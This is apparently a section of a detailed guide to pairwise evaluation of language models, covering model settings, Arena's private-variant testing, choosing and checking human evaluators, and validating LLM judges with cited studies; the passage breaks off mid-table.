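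Sampling several answers from each model for the same prompt is most useful when prompts are scarce, as with expert-written tasks, or when the evaluator wants to know whether a failure is typical. Asking the judge again about the same two answers measures only how much the judge varies. The evaluator should average the results across samples rather than keep the best one, because the best of five overstates how well an erratic model performs, unless the product will also generate five answers and pick one.

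### Identical or recommended settings

Giving every model identical settings shows which one does better under those settings. This suits a company that has already fixed its system prompt and output limit, or a researcher testing one change to a model. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* reports that WebDev Arena, as it used to be called, gave every model the same system prompt. The prompt described the model as an expert front-end engineer, told it to think step by step and promised a $1 million tip for good work.

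Identical settings may still affect models differently. A prompt tuned on one model may suit that model best, and an instruction to think step by step may add little for a model that already reasons before it answers. Effort labels such as "high" also aren't comparable across developers, since each developer decides what they mean.

The alternative is to run each model as its developer recommends. This shows which model does better when each developer configures its own, and it is closer to what a customer who follows the documentation will get. However, the result then also depends on the developer's skill in configuring the model and how much computing the developer chose to use. Arena has changed its approach to system prompts several times. The policy LMArena (2025) published that May allowed a developer to recommend one, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026),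 dated 30 April, allowed the developer to choose it. The version online in late October 2026 does not mention system prompts.

For a purchasing decision, the best settings are the ones the product will use, including its limits on cost and delay. If those settings are undecided, the evaluator can run both models at two effort levels and compare all four combinations. If the same model wins all four, effort doesn't affect the decision. Comparing only each model's highest-scoring entry can exaggerate a lead. On the September front-end leaderboard, Opus 5 at max effort was 63 points ahead of Grok 4.6 at high effort, which corresponds to a 59% win rate. With both models at the setting their developers call high, the lead was 36 points, or 55%.

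### Cut-off answers, refusals and revealed names

An output limit can decide a comparison without anyone noticing. If the limit includes reasoning, a model that reasons at length may have few tokens left for its answer, or none. Most services report why the model stopped, and the evaluator should save that code with every answer. If the product has the same limit, the cut-off answers are part of what users would see and should stay in. Otherwise the evaluator should raise the limit and rerun both models. (An output limit is a poor way to make answers equally long, a problem that belongs with length bias.)

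Dropping answers cut off by the token limit usually favours the model that produced them. Suppose model B reaches the limit on 40 of 400 prompts and wins 4 of those comparisons and 200 of the other 360. Its win rate is 51% on the full set but 55.6% without the cut-off answers.

Refusals should also stay in the evaluation, because declining a request is part of how a model behaves. The judge can decide whether declining was the better answer, and counting refusals separately shows how much they contribute to the result. The evaluator can retry timeouts and server errors, using the same rule for both models, and report any that persist. A block by the provider's content filter needs its own label, since the same model might answer on another provider.

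Some answers reveal which model wrote them, for example by naming its developer. A judge that favours that model can then vote for it regardless of the answer's quality. Arena filters out votes where it detects such a leak, and its *FAQ* says that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. In a private evaluation, a text search for model and company names finds most cases. The evaluator can replace the name with a neutral phrase, or remove the prompt for both models if it asks about the model's identity. A system prompt that tells models not to name themselves also works, but it becomes part of the configuration.

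Earlier turns of a conversation can favour one side too. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its direct chats with a single model into anonymous comparisons. It found that models had an advantage when the earlier replies came from a model by the same developer, and it now corrects its scores for this. An evaluator who uses multi-turn prompts should record which model wrote the earlier replies and, if possible, use replies from a developer with no model in the comparison.

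### Entering the best of several variants

A developer often has several candidate versions of a new model. If it tests them all privately and publishes only the highest score, that score will be too high on average, even when the candidates are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus sampling error, and picking the highest favours candidates whose error raised their score. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best score is too high by an average of 0.56σ with two candidates, 1.54σ with ten, 1.87σ with twenty and 2.25σ with fifty.

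Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google being tested on Arena's main site between January and March 2025, and none from academic labs. They also simulated the benefit of testing multiple variants from a family with an average score of 1200. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from twenty. The two figures can't describe the same simulation, because more variants should produce a larger gain. Under the normal model, the 100-point gain requires the scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the 50-point gain requires about 27.

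Arena's *Our response* likewise argued that the researchers had chosen the variance themselves and that this choice determined the result. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. That estimate is plausible if chance is the only source of the gain. A score based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

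But candidates also differ in quality, and fresh votes don't remove that part of the gain. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant receives 1,000 votes, which adds an error of about 11 points. The highest score would then be about 46 points above the true average. Roughly 11 of those points would be luck, which would disappear with more votes, and the other 35 would be real. Arena regards the real part as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a competitor that enters only one variant doesn't get this benefit, and "best" here means the variant that Arena's voters like most.

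In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also tested the live site by entering the same vision model, Aya Vision 8B, twice without telling Arena that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Each score had an uncertainty of about 20 points, and Arena correctly replied that a gap of this size was ordinary statistical noise. But a developer allowed to keep only the higher score would benefit from that noise. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is only slightly larger than its uncertainty.

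### Llama 4 Maverick and Arena's present rules

The high-scoring variant may also differ from the model released to the public. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), credited "an experimental chat version" with an Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The downloadable model was a different version. Arena said, in a statement Willison also quoted, that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which noted that the differences between models' scores were often marginal.

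Arena's policy as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a developer test as many unreleased variants as Arena has capacity for. The developer receives the results privately and can withdraw a variant at any time. Only publicly available models appear on the leaderboard. If a model's votes date from before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the entry if the two differ.

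These rules address the Maverick problem and most of the luck in a best-of-several score. They omit the two main changes that Singh and colleagues proposed: publishing the score of every variant and setting a public limit on the number of variants, for example three at a time. So a reader of the leaderboard can't tell whether a model was the only variant tested or the best of thirty.

Arena also sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the paid service, which gives AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses based on users' judgments, had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, describes the platform as "free and independent". Arena's customers have an interest in the private testing rules, though the sales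 don't show that payment affects a model's score. Arena publishes the code that calculates the rankings, but outsiders also need the votes to check them. In its May 2025 policy, Arena promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, but it now promises only a portion of the platform's data.

The same selection effect can arise inside a company without intent to mislead. A team might try eight system prompts with its new model, keep the one with the highest win rate and compare it with a current model that still has its original prompt. To avoid this, the team can try the same number of configurations for each model, choose each model's best on one set of prompts and measure the win rate on another. It should also report how many configurations it tried. If the new model's lead is much smaller on the second set, part of the original lead came from the selection.

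## Choosing human evaluators

Human evaluators are usually crowd workers from a recruitment platform, experts in the subject, or users of the product. These groups can judge the same answers differently, so the team running the evaluation should choose the group that suits the decision it has to make.

| Pool | Judges well | Cost | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Clarity, tone, general usefulness | Low pay, quick to recruit | Specialist errors and professional standards |
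| Domain experts | Correctness, omissions, professional standards | High pay, slow to recruit | What a layperson finds clear or comforting |
| The product's users | Whether an answer meets their own need | Little or no pay, but the product must collect votes | Errors they can't recognise, and the views of users who don't vote |

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, paid crowd workers £9 an hour to talk to two models and compare them. Each comparison took about 15 minutes and cost about £2.25. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, paid experts an average of $31 an hour to rank three research reports. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes and gave three pairwise verdicts, which cost about $8 each.

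Users' votes cost less, but the people who choose to vote may differ from those who don't. Inviting a random sample of users and recording how many respond gives some idea of how serious this problem is. Laypeople also overlook errors. Petrova and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people giving feedback underweight factual mistakes and are swayed by assertive wording. A legal or medical product therefore needs experts to check correctness, even if its users are the best judges of clarity.

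### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two human evaluators give the same verdict. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if each person kept the same overall mix of verdicts but gave them independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Suppose two people judge the same 100 pairs:

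| | Second prefers A | Second prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prefers A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| First prefers B | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pairs. Chance alone would produce 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 62% agreement, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47.

Kappa depends on how the team codes the verdicts. Suppose both people saw the answers in the same random order, and the team recorded "left" or "right" instead of A or B. Each person would then choose the left answer about half the time, so chance agreement would fall to about 50%, and the same 80 matching verdicts would give a kappa of 0.60. A team should therefore report raw agreement alongside kappa and say how it coded the verdicts and treated ties.

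For ratings on a scale, weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. By convention, a kappa between 0.40 and 0.60 indicates moderate agreement and anything higher is substantial, but these bands are arbitrary. Agreement among experts on the same task is a better standard.

### Where experts and crowd workers differ

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) used that yardstick in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Three experts and a group of crowd workers rated 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. Across 21 rating questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different", the experts found the remark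 dismissive. One of four crowd workers agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions. On one set of conversations, the crowd workers were still less reliable than the experts after an hour of training.

But the experts' ratings are not always the right target. On six of the questions, the crowd's ratings were closer than the experts' to those of the people who had asked for support (median kappa 0.33 against 0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that both groups may simply have rated generously. Still, a team should ask users whether they feel understood, and counsellors whether a reply follows good counselling practice.

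Hwang and colleagues examined how closely an expert's field has to match the question. Their experts compared AI-written research reports, mostly on computer science, and the team checked these preferences against an automated benchmark's scores. The preferences matched the benchmark on 65.0% of 60 pairs when experts chose questions in or near their own field, and on 57.3% of 75 pairs when they wrote questions about topics they knew intimately. With so few pairs, the gap could easily be chance, and the questions also differed between the two groups.

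In a follow-up, the experts saw the model judge's reasons for disagreeing with them about which passages were irrelevant. They deferred to the model more often on questions near their field than on their own questions, where they usually regarded the disagreement as a matter of opinion. Hwang and colleagues recommend deep experts for checking detailed content and near-experts for representing general users. If experts write their own questions, though, the evaluation team has less control over the mix of prompts.

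Even in the main test, with randomly assigned questions, two experts gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of pairs, counting a tie as a separate verdict. Separate ratings of each report's qualities helped explain the disagreement. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another cared more about whether citations supported the claims. Collecting these ratings roughly doubled the time per task, to 90 minutes, but a team may need them to explain why a model won.

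### When the verdicts change but the ranking doesn't

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons among six models, to measure the effect of changing the evaluator pool. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs, so a pool's overall verdict often depends on the rule for resolving splits. To avoid this problem, Jha used only the 2,885 pairs on which each pool was unanimous.

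On these pairs, the experts and the crowd gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts named opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparable cases. Yet in each dataset, both groups' verdicts ranked the six models in the same order.

Both results can hold because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a model is in 1,000 comparisons and the pools pick opposite winners in 92 of them. If switching pools turns 50 of its losses into wins and 42 of its wins into losses, its win rate rises by only 0.8 points. On MultiPref, switching from experts to the crowd changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

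Two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. That difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The gaps between neighbours on the six-model leaderboard were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping but did not.

A larger leaderboard fits more models into the same range. If ten models were evenly spaced across the 20 points that these six covered, neighbours would be about 2.2 points apart. Each of the nine neighbouring pairs would then have about a 20% chance of swapping, so the probability of at least one swap would be 1 − 0.80⁹, or about 0.86. With twenty models, a swap would be almost certain.

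The 0.86 is a rough estimate, and the formula behind it may overstate the risk. For six evenly spaced models, the formula gives 0.28, the same figure Jha got by resampling the real comparisons. That match is partly a coincidence, because the real gaps are uneven and putting them into the formula gives about 0.6. The formula could also understate the risk, since real leaderboards often bunch models more tightly than even spacing would. Most swaps would involve models of nearly equal strength, so a buyer would lose little by choosing the wrong one.

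MultiPref has only two experts and two crowd workers judge each pair of responses, so it can't show how often two other experts would contradict the first two. Some of the 9.2% may reflect individual taste instead of expertise. Even if the ranking is stable, expert and crowd verdicts on individual pairs aren't interchangeable. This difference matters most when the verdicts serve as reference labels for a model judge, and all three judges that Jha tested agreed more with the crowd than with the experts.

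### HUMAINE and differences between groups of users

Petrova and colleagues, who work for the recruitment platform Prolific, built HUMAINE to find out whether different groups of people prefer different models. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models, filling 22 strata defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. They weighted the results to match census data. Arena, by contrast, ranks models using votes from whoever visits its site.

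Each participant chose a topic and talked to two anonymous models side by side for at least three turns. Every message went to both models, so the user's side of the two conversations was identical. In separate conversations, a brief answer from one model and a long tutorial from the other would have led to different follow-up questions. But a reply to one model's question may not make sense in the other conversation. The design is therefore better for comparing how models handle the same requests than for testing how well they guide a conversation.

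Participants then named a winner or a tie on five dimensions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted, trust and safety, and the overall winner. The models ranked differently on each dimension, with Grok 3 second on task performance but eighth on communication style. Participants chose a tie 65% of the time on trust and safety, compared with 10% for the overall winner, probably because ordinary conversations rarely test safety. A team that wants to compare models on safety needs prompts designed to test it.

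Participants' preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall leader, ranked first among older users in both countries.

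Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, so chance probably accounts for some of these shifts. But the strata had similar numbers of comparisons, so chance alone does not explain why age stands out. A more serious problem is that participants chose their own topics. If older people asked about different things, part of the age effect comes from the prompts. Showing every age group the same pairs of answers would separate the effect of age from the effect of the prompts.

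### Averaging disagreement or reporting it

Evaluation teams can treat disagreement between evaluators as noise or as a real difference in what people want. Treating it as noise assumes that one answer is better and some people misjudged it, so the remedy is clearer instructions, more training and a majority vote. But if people want different things, a majority vote hides part of the result, and the team should recruit enough people from each group to report a separate win rate for each. For example, if 60% of younger users and 40% of older users prefer model B, an average of 50% would wrongly suggest that neither group has a preference.

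Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, favour the second view. Based on nine experts' ratings of business proposals, they argue that experts can apply different but reasonable standards. Their data also contain signs of noise. When experts rated some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The published percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so this is weak evidence about how much experts change their minds.

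A team can test whether disagreement comes from differing tastes or from noise by showing each person some of the same pairs again after a delay. If people repeat their own verdicts 90% of the time but agree with one another only 60% of the time, their tastes differ. If they repeat their own verdicts only 60% of the time, noise is enough to explain the disagreement. In MultiPref, the pools disagreed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were close. Errors on close calls alone don't easily explain this, although a strong model and a weak one can still give equally good answers to an easy prompt.

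Either approach requires the team to store every verdict with an anonymous identifier for the person who gave it. Jha had to abandon two other datasets: one had a single participant per conversation, and the other had no record of who gave which rating. If groups do disagree, the overall result also depends on their weights. HUMAINE used census shares, but a company would use the make-up of its own customers. (Voting rules for divided populations are a matter for ranking.)

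### How many people should judge each pair

Teams usually collect three to five annotations per item, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). Earlier research supports both fewer and more. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), one rating on each of n documents gave a more stable ranking than two ratings on each of half as many. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could make model comparisons more reproducible.

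The difference probably comes from what each study measured. If a team is estimating an average win rate, a new prompt usually adds more information than a second opinion on an old one. To measure how much people disagree about a particular answer, the team needs many opinions on that answer. Reference labels also need several verdicts per pair, because otherwise one person's mistake would count as the truth.

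The total number of evaluators matters too. Suppose evaluators' leanings towards model B have a standard deviation of 10 points. If five people share the work equally, the choice of people adds a standard error of 10 / √5, or 4.5 points, however many prompts they judge. With fifty people, it adds 1.4 points. Pandita and colleagues found a similar effect in simulations based on a dataset in which the same people rated comments in batches of 20. Distinguishing two models by accuracy took 500 ratings when the analysis ignored the batches and 2,500 when it accounted for them.

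### Recruiting, briefing and blinding

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues required evaluators to have at least four years of experience in the occupation and evidence of promotion or professional recognition. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training session and a quiz. A smaller project can get much of the benefit from a short test built around mistakes that a practitioner would notice.

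The instructions should describe the intended user, define what counts as a serious fault, and specify whether evaluators should look facts up. A few practice pairs can show whether evaluators have understood the instructions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants rated five practice questions, discussed them as a group, and had to reach at least 80% agreement with expert ratings before starting. They were to do at most 60 evaluations per session, to limit fatigue. A high agreement threshold can also exclude people whose tastes legitimately differ, so the practice pairs should have a clear right answer.

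Removing model names is often not enough to hide which model wrote each answer. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may have recognised OpenAI's models by their dashes and Claude by its use of the first person, and that Grok sometimes named itself. The team running the evaluation can ask evaluators at the end to guess which model wrote each answer. If the guesses are much better than chance, the team should check whether those who guessed correctly also favoured a particular model. A company's own developers are poor evaluators because they know their model's style and want it to win.

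Many teams also ask evaluators for a written reason, which can help explain a result but is a weak check on the verdict. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 Prolific workers to choose between pairs of answers and then justify their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. The workers missed 91% of these swaps, and their explanations were as long as those they gave for their real choices. The page showed only one answer, which made the swap harder to spot. Keeping both answers visible while people write their reasons, and letting them change the verdict, would avoid that problem.

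### Careless clicking and pasted tasks

Attention checks are items with a known correct answer. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) describes a study with three checks in every 30 posts, each telling the participant which label to choose. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two. In a pairwise task with three options (left, right or tie), a person clicking at random would pass 26% of the time under that rule, but only about 2% of the time with six checks and at most one failure allowed. A natural check for pairwise work is a pair in which one answer responds to a different question.

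These checks catch careless people but not those who paste the task into a chatbot, which can easily pass them. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran a survey with open-ended questions in summer 2025 and recorded participants' typing, copying and pasting. Fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific appeared to use a language model, compared with more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Another 50 people on Prolific were asked not to use AI, and none appeared to, but use was already so low that chance could explain the drop. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered the quality of the data.

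*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written responses from crowd workers. Forty-four had seen answers that a language model appeared to have written, and 28 of those 44 mentioned suspiciously fast completion as a sign.

Evaluators give pairwise verdicts by clicking, so there is no text to inspect for signs of chatbot use. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look for correlations between workers' answers instead. A simple version is to have several popular chatbots judge the same pairs, then look more closely at anyone whose verdicts match one chatbot's far more often than other people's do.

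A newer risk is that AI agents complete whole tasks in place of human evaluators. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific participants and 17% of AI agents passed a video attention check.

Evaluators who ask a chatbot for advice can also distort the result. In an experiment reported in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labelled text, some of them after seeing a model's suggestions. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, but didn't work any faster. When the researchers scored the model against these workers' labels, its F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels. In a pairwise evaluation, a chatbot's preferences could similarly be counted in the win rate as human judgments.

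The team should set its exclusion rules before it sees which model is winning, and report the win rate with and without the excluded evaluators. Signs that an evaluator used a chatbot are inconclusive, so leaving out suspect verdicts is fairer than withholding pay. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the evaluators they suspected.

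## Choosing and validating a language-model judge

Model judges are much cheaper than people. On *Magis-Bench* (2026), a set of 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for magistrates, having one model grade another's answers cost $4.43 to $5.91, or 6 to 8 cents per question. In HUMAINE, each comparison by a crowd worker cost £2.25. But a model's verdict is only useful if it matches what the right people would have said, which depends on the judge, its prompt and the task. Evaluators should therefore test candidate judges on the kind of pairs they will judge.

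### A selection procedure

1. Draw about 200 pairs from the evaluation's own prompts and models. Cover every stratum and include models that are close in quality.
2. Ask at least three people from the relevant annotator pool to judge each pair.
3. Run several candidate judges on the same pairs in both orders, using the prompt and output format planned for the main evaluation.
4. Choose the judge and prompt on half of the pairs, then measure agreement with the human verdicts on the other half.
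5. Compare that figure with how well the people agree with one another.
6. Break down the judge's errors by stratum and by which model people preferred, and read some of them.
7. Record the judge's version, settings and prompt, and keep the labelled pairs for later checks.

Some recent benchmarks follow parts of this procedure. *PLawBench* (2026) had three legal experts grade answers to at least a tenth of the questions in each area of law, then chose Gemini 3.0 Pro from three candidate judges because its scores correlated best with the experts'. *L2-Bench* (2026), which covers language teaching, compared nine combinations of judge and prompt. The best matched 91.1% of 875 human verdicts on individual criteria. But those verdicts came from only 48 tasks, so they carry less information than 875 independent ones. Some of the best combination's lead over the other eight is also due to luck.

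### How little 20 pairs can show

Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, needed a judge to compare two ways of adapting a model to people's preferences. They tested candidates on pairs of answers from three datasets, where the preferred answer was known. In the table, I added exact 95% intervals for GLM-5.1, the judge they chose, and assumed that the rival they rejected judged the same number of pairs.

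| Dataset | Pairs | GLM-5.1 correct | 95% interval | Rival correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20 | 14 (70%) | 46–88% | 10 (50%) |
| Factual misconceptions | 20 | 12 (60%) | 36–81% | 16 (80%) |
| Stack Exchange questions | 40 | 26 (65%) | 48–79% | 26 (65%) |
| Total | 80 | 52 (65%) | 54–75% | 52 (65%) |

Krishnan and colleagues describe GLM-5.1's three results as "all clearly above chance", but each interval includes 50%. A judge that guessed would get at least 14 of 20 right about 6% of the time, and at least 12 of 20 about 25% of the time. Only the combined result rules out guessing. Krishnan and colleagues rejected the rival judge because it scored 50% on mathematics, although its total was the same as GLM-5.1's. A better reason for choosing GLM-5.1 was that it came from a different family from the models in the experiment, which reduces the risk of a judge preferring models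 from its own family.

With 200 pairs, a judge that gets 70% right has a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 76%. To compare two judges, the evaluator should look at the pairs on which exactly one of them is right. If there are 40 such pairs among the 200, one judge needs to be right on at least 27 of them, a lead of seven percentage points overall, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference.

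Average agreement can also hide a stratum where the judge is useless. In a later test by Krishnan and colleagues, a judge matched 98% of the labels on pairs about code correctness but only 45% on pairs about code security, with 300 pairs in each set. A judge can also abstain too often to be usable on a stratum. GLM-5.1 abstained on most pairs of therapy responses, so the team had to use its backup judge there.

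### Which people the judge agrees with

The claim that a judge "agrees with humans 80% of the time" is incomplete if it leaves out who the annotators were. The table shows how far Jha's three open-weight judges sided with MultiPref's crowd workers over its experts, on the pairs where each judge gave the same verdict in both presentation orders.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Gap |
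|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

On the full samples, the gaps shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of them could be due to chance, but the direction is the same for every judge. Jha suggests that developers may train their models on crowd workers' preferences, but could not test this without information about the training data. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who needs expert judgment should not rely on validation against crowd labels.

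The comparison with people also has to be fair. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had five model judges score 1,182 answers in Indian languages that three people had also scored. On task quality, a judge's scores correlated with one person's at 0.42 on average, while two people's scores correlated at 0.47. The judges' correlation with the average of all three people's scores was 0.52, so they appeared to beat human agreement. Averaging cancels some of each person's quirks, which makes it easier for a judge to correlate with the average than with any one person.

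For pairwise verdicts, the evaluator can leave out each of the three human annotators in turn and keep the pairs on which the other two agree. The judge is good enough if it matches those two about as often as the annotator left out does. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports a formal version called the alternative annotator test. Its judge's grades for model-written answers correlated with the average human grade at 0.64, yet the judge failed the test. It graded only 15 such answers, so both results are uncertain.

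### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

A judge can often be wrong about single pairs and still rank models correctly. Suppose it matches the human verdict with probability a, regardless of which model people preferred. If B's win rate among people is W, its win rate with the judge is

W_judge = 50% + (2a − 1) × (W − 50%)

With a = 65% and W = 60%, the judge picks B on 53% of pairs. B's lead is less than a third of its true size, but B still comes first, and enough prompts will make that clear. Errors that favour one model can reverse the ranking. If people prefer B on 45% of pairs and the judge is right 90% of the time, but every error favours B, the judge picks B on 55% of pairs. The evaluator should therefore measure accuracy separately on the pairs that people awarded to each model.

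Gao and colleagues ranked 12 judges twice, once by accuracy on single pairs and once by how closely each judge's ranking of models matched a human ranking. The two rankings of judges differed substantially, even when both came from the same prompts, answers and human verdicts.

The table combines Gao and colleagues' results with those of Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) in *REIFE*, and shows a similar pattern. The first two columns of figures, from Liu and colleagues, give percent accuracy on single pairs. The last two, from Gao and colleagues, give the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 18 models. The two studies may have used different releases of the OpenAI models.

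| Judge | Pairs, average of four datasets | Pairs, MT-Bench | Ranking, Arena-Hard prompts | Ranking, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 79.8 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.9 | 82.2 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 78.7 | 82.5 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4 | 80.2 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 70.3 | 73.0 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0 | 72.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
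| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 59.8 | 66.3 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

Accuracy on pairs separates good judges from bad ones, but it is a poor guide for choosing among judges of similar accuracy. Qwen-2.5-72B had the highest MT-Bench accuracy in the table, but it ranked models less well on AlpacaEval's prompts than Llama-3.1-8B, which was ten points less accurate. Perhaps it made more errors in favour of particular models.

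A high ranking correlation is also easy to get when the models differ widely in strength. Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pairs of models with similar Arena scores. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, agreement with Arena fell by 25 points for models about 40 Arena points apart, a gap that corresponds to a 56% win rate for the stronger model. This drop means the judge put about 12 more of every 100 pairs of models in the wrong order. A team choosing between two versions of its own model is usually comparing models of similar strength, so a benchmark's 0.95 correlation with Arena is weak evidence that it will rank the two versions correctly.

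### What judge benchmarks test

Public benchmarks can help an evaluator choose which judges to try. LLMBar tests whether a judge can tell which of two answers follows the instruction. It has 100 natural pairs as well as a set of adversarial ones, and people agree on at least 90% of each kind. In Liu and colleagues' 2024 tests, GPT-4o scored 97.5% on the natural pairs and 84.5% on the adversarial ones, while OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 92.5% and 88.6%.

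JudgeBench concentrates on reasoning, according to *AJ-Bench* (2026), and its pairs often require specialist knowledge. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports a score of only about 64% for GPT-4o. Newer models do far better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports 93.5% for Kimi K3 on the portion it used for testing.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties, as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes. Outside the ties section, each prompt comes with one good answer and three worse ones, so guessing gives 25%. Scores depend heavily on the format:

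- Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score each answer separately from 1 to 10. It gave the good answer the highest score in 71.7% of cases, with ties for first place counted as errors.
- Their best result was 85.8%, from a cheaper model with an added criterion and eight scores averaged per answer.
- GPT-6 saw all four answers together and chose correctly on 75% of a 100-prompt sample in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), with an interval of 66% to 83%.
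- Kimi K3 reached 94.4% on Cao and colleagues' version, which shows two answers at a time. If errors were independent, a judge with that accuracy would pick the best of four about 84% of the time.

Reference labels that models helped create may also favor some judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoided RewardBench 2 because several of its sections have such labels. The benchmark's factuality labels, for example, rely on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, which could make judges from those families look more accurate than they are.

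These benchmarks mainly test whether a judge can spot checkable errors. On Arena-Expert, a dataset of human votes, the judges in *JudgeProfile* scored only 59% to 66%. Disagreement among the voters must explain part of that gap, but a judge that scores 94% on RewardBench 2 won't necessarily predict people's preferences equally well.

### Prompts, rubrics and longer reasoning

Choosing the right judge matters more than refining its prompt. Liu and colleagues tested 25 open-weight models as judges, each with the same 15 protocols (a protocol is the prompt or series of prompts that produces a verdict). They used 1,030 human-labelled pairs from LLMBar, MT-Bench and InstruSum, a set of summaries written to specific requirements, and averaged accuracy over both answer orders. Average accuracy ranged from 50.3% to 84.2% across judges but only from 60.8% to 67.9% across protocols. Ranking the judges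 with the simplest protocol gave nearly the same order as averaging over all 15 (a correlation of 0.983). An evaluator can therefore compare judges with one plain prompt and refine the prompt afterwards.

The table gives each protocol's accuracy in percent, first averaged over all 25 judges and then using the best judge for each dataset.

| Protocol | All judges | Best judges |
|---|---|---|
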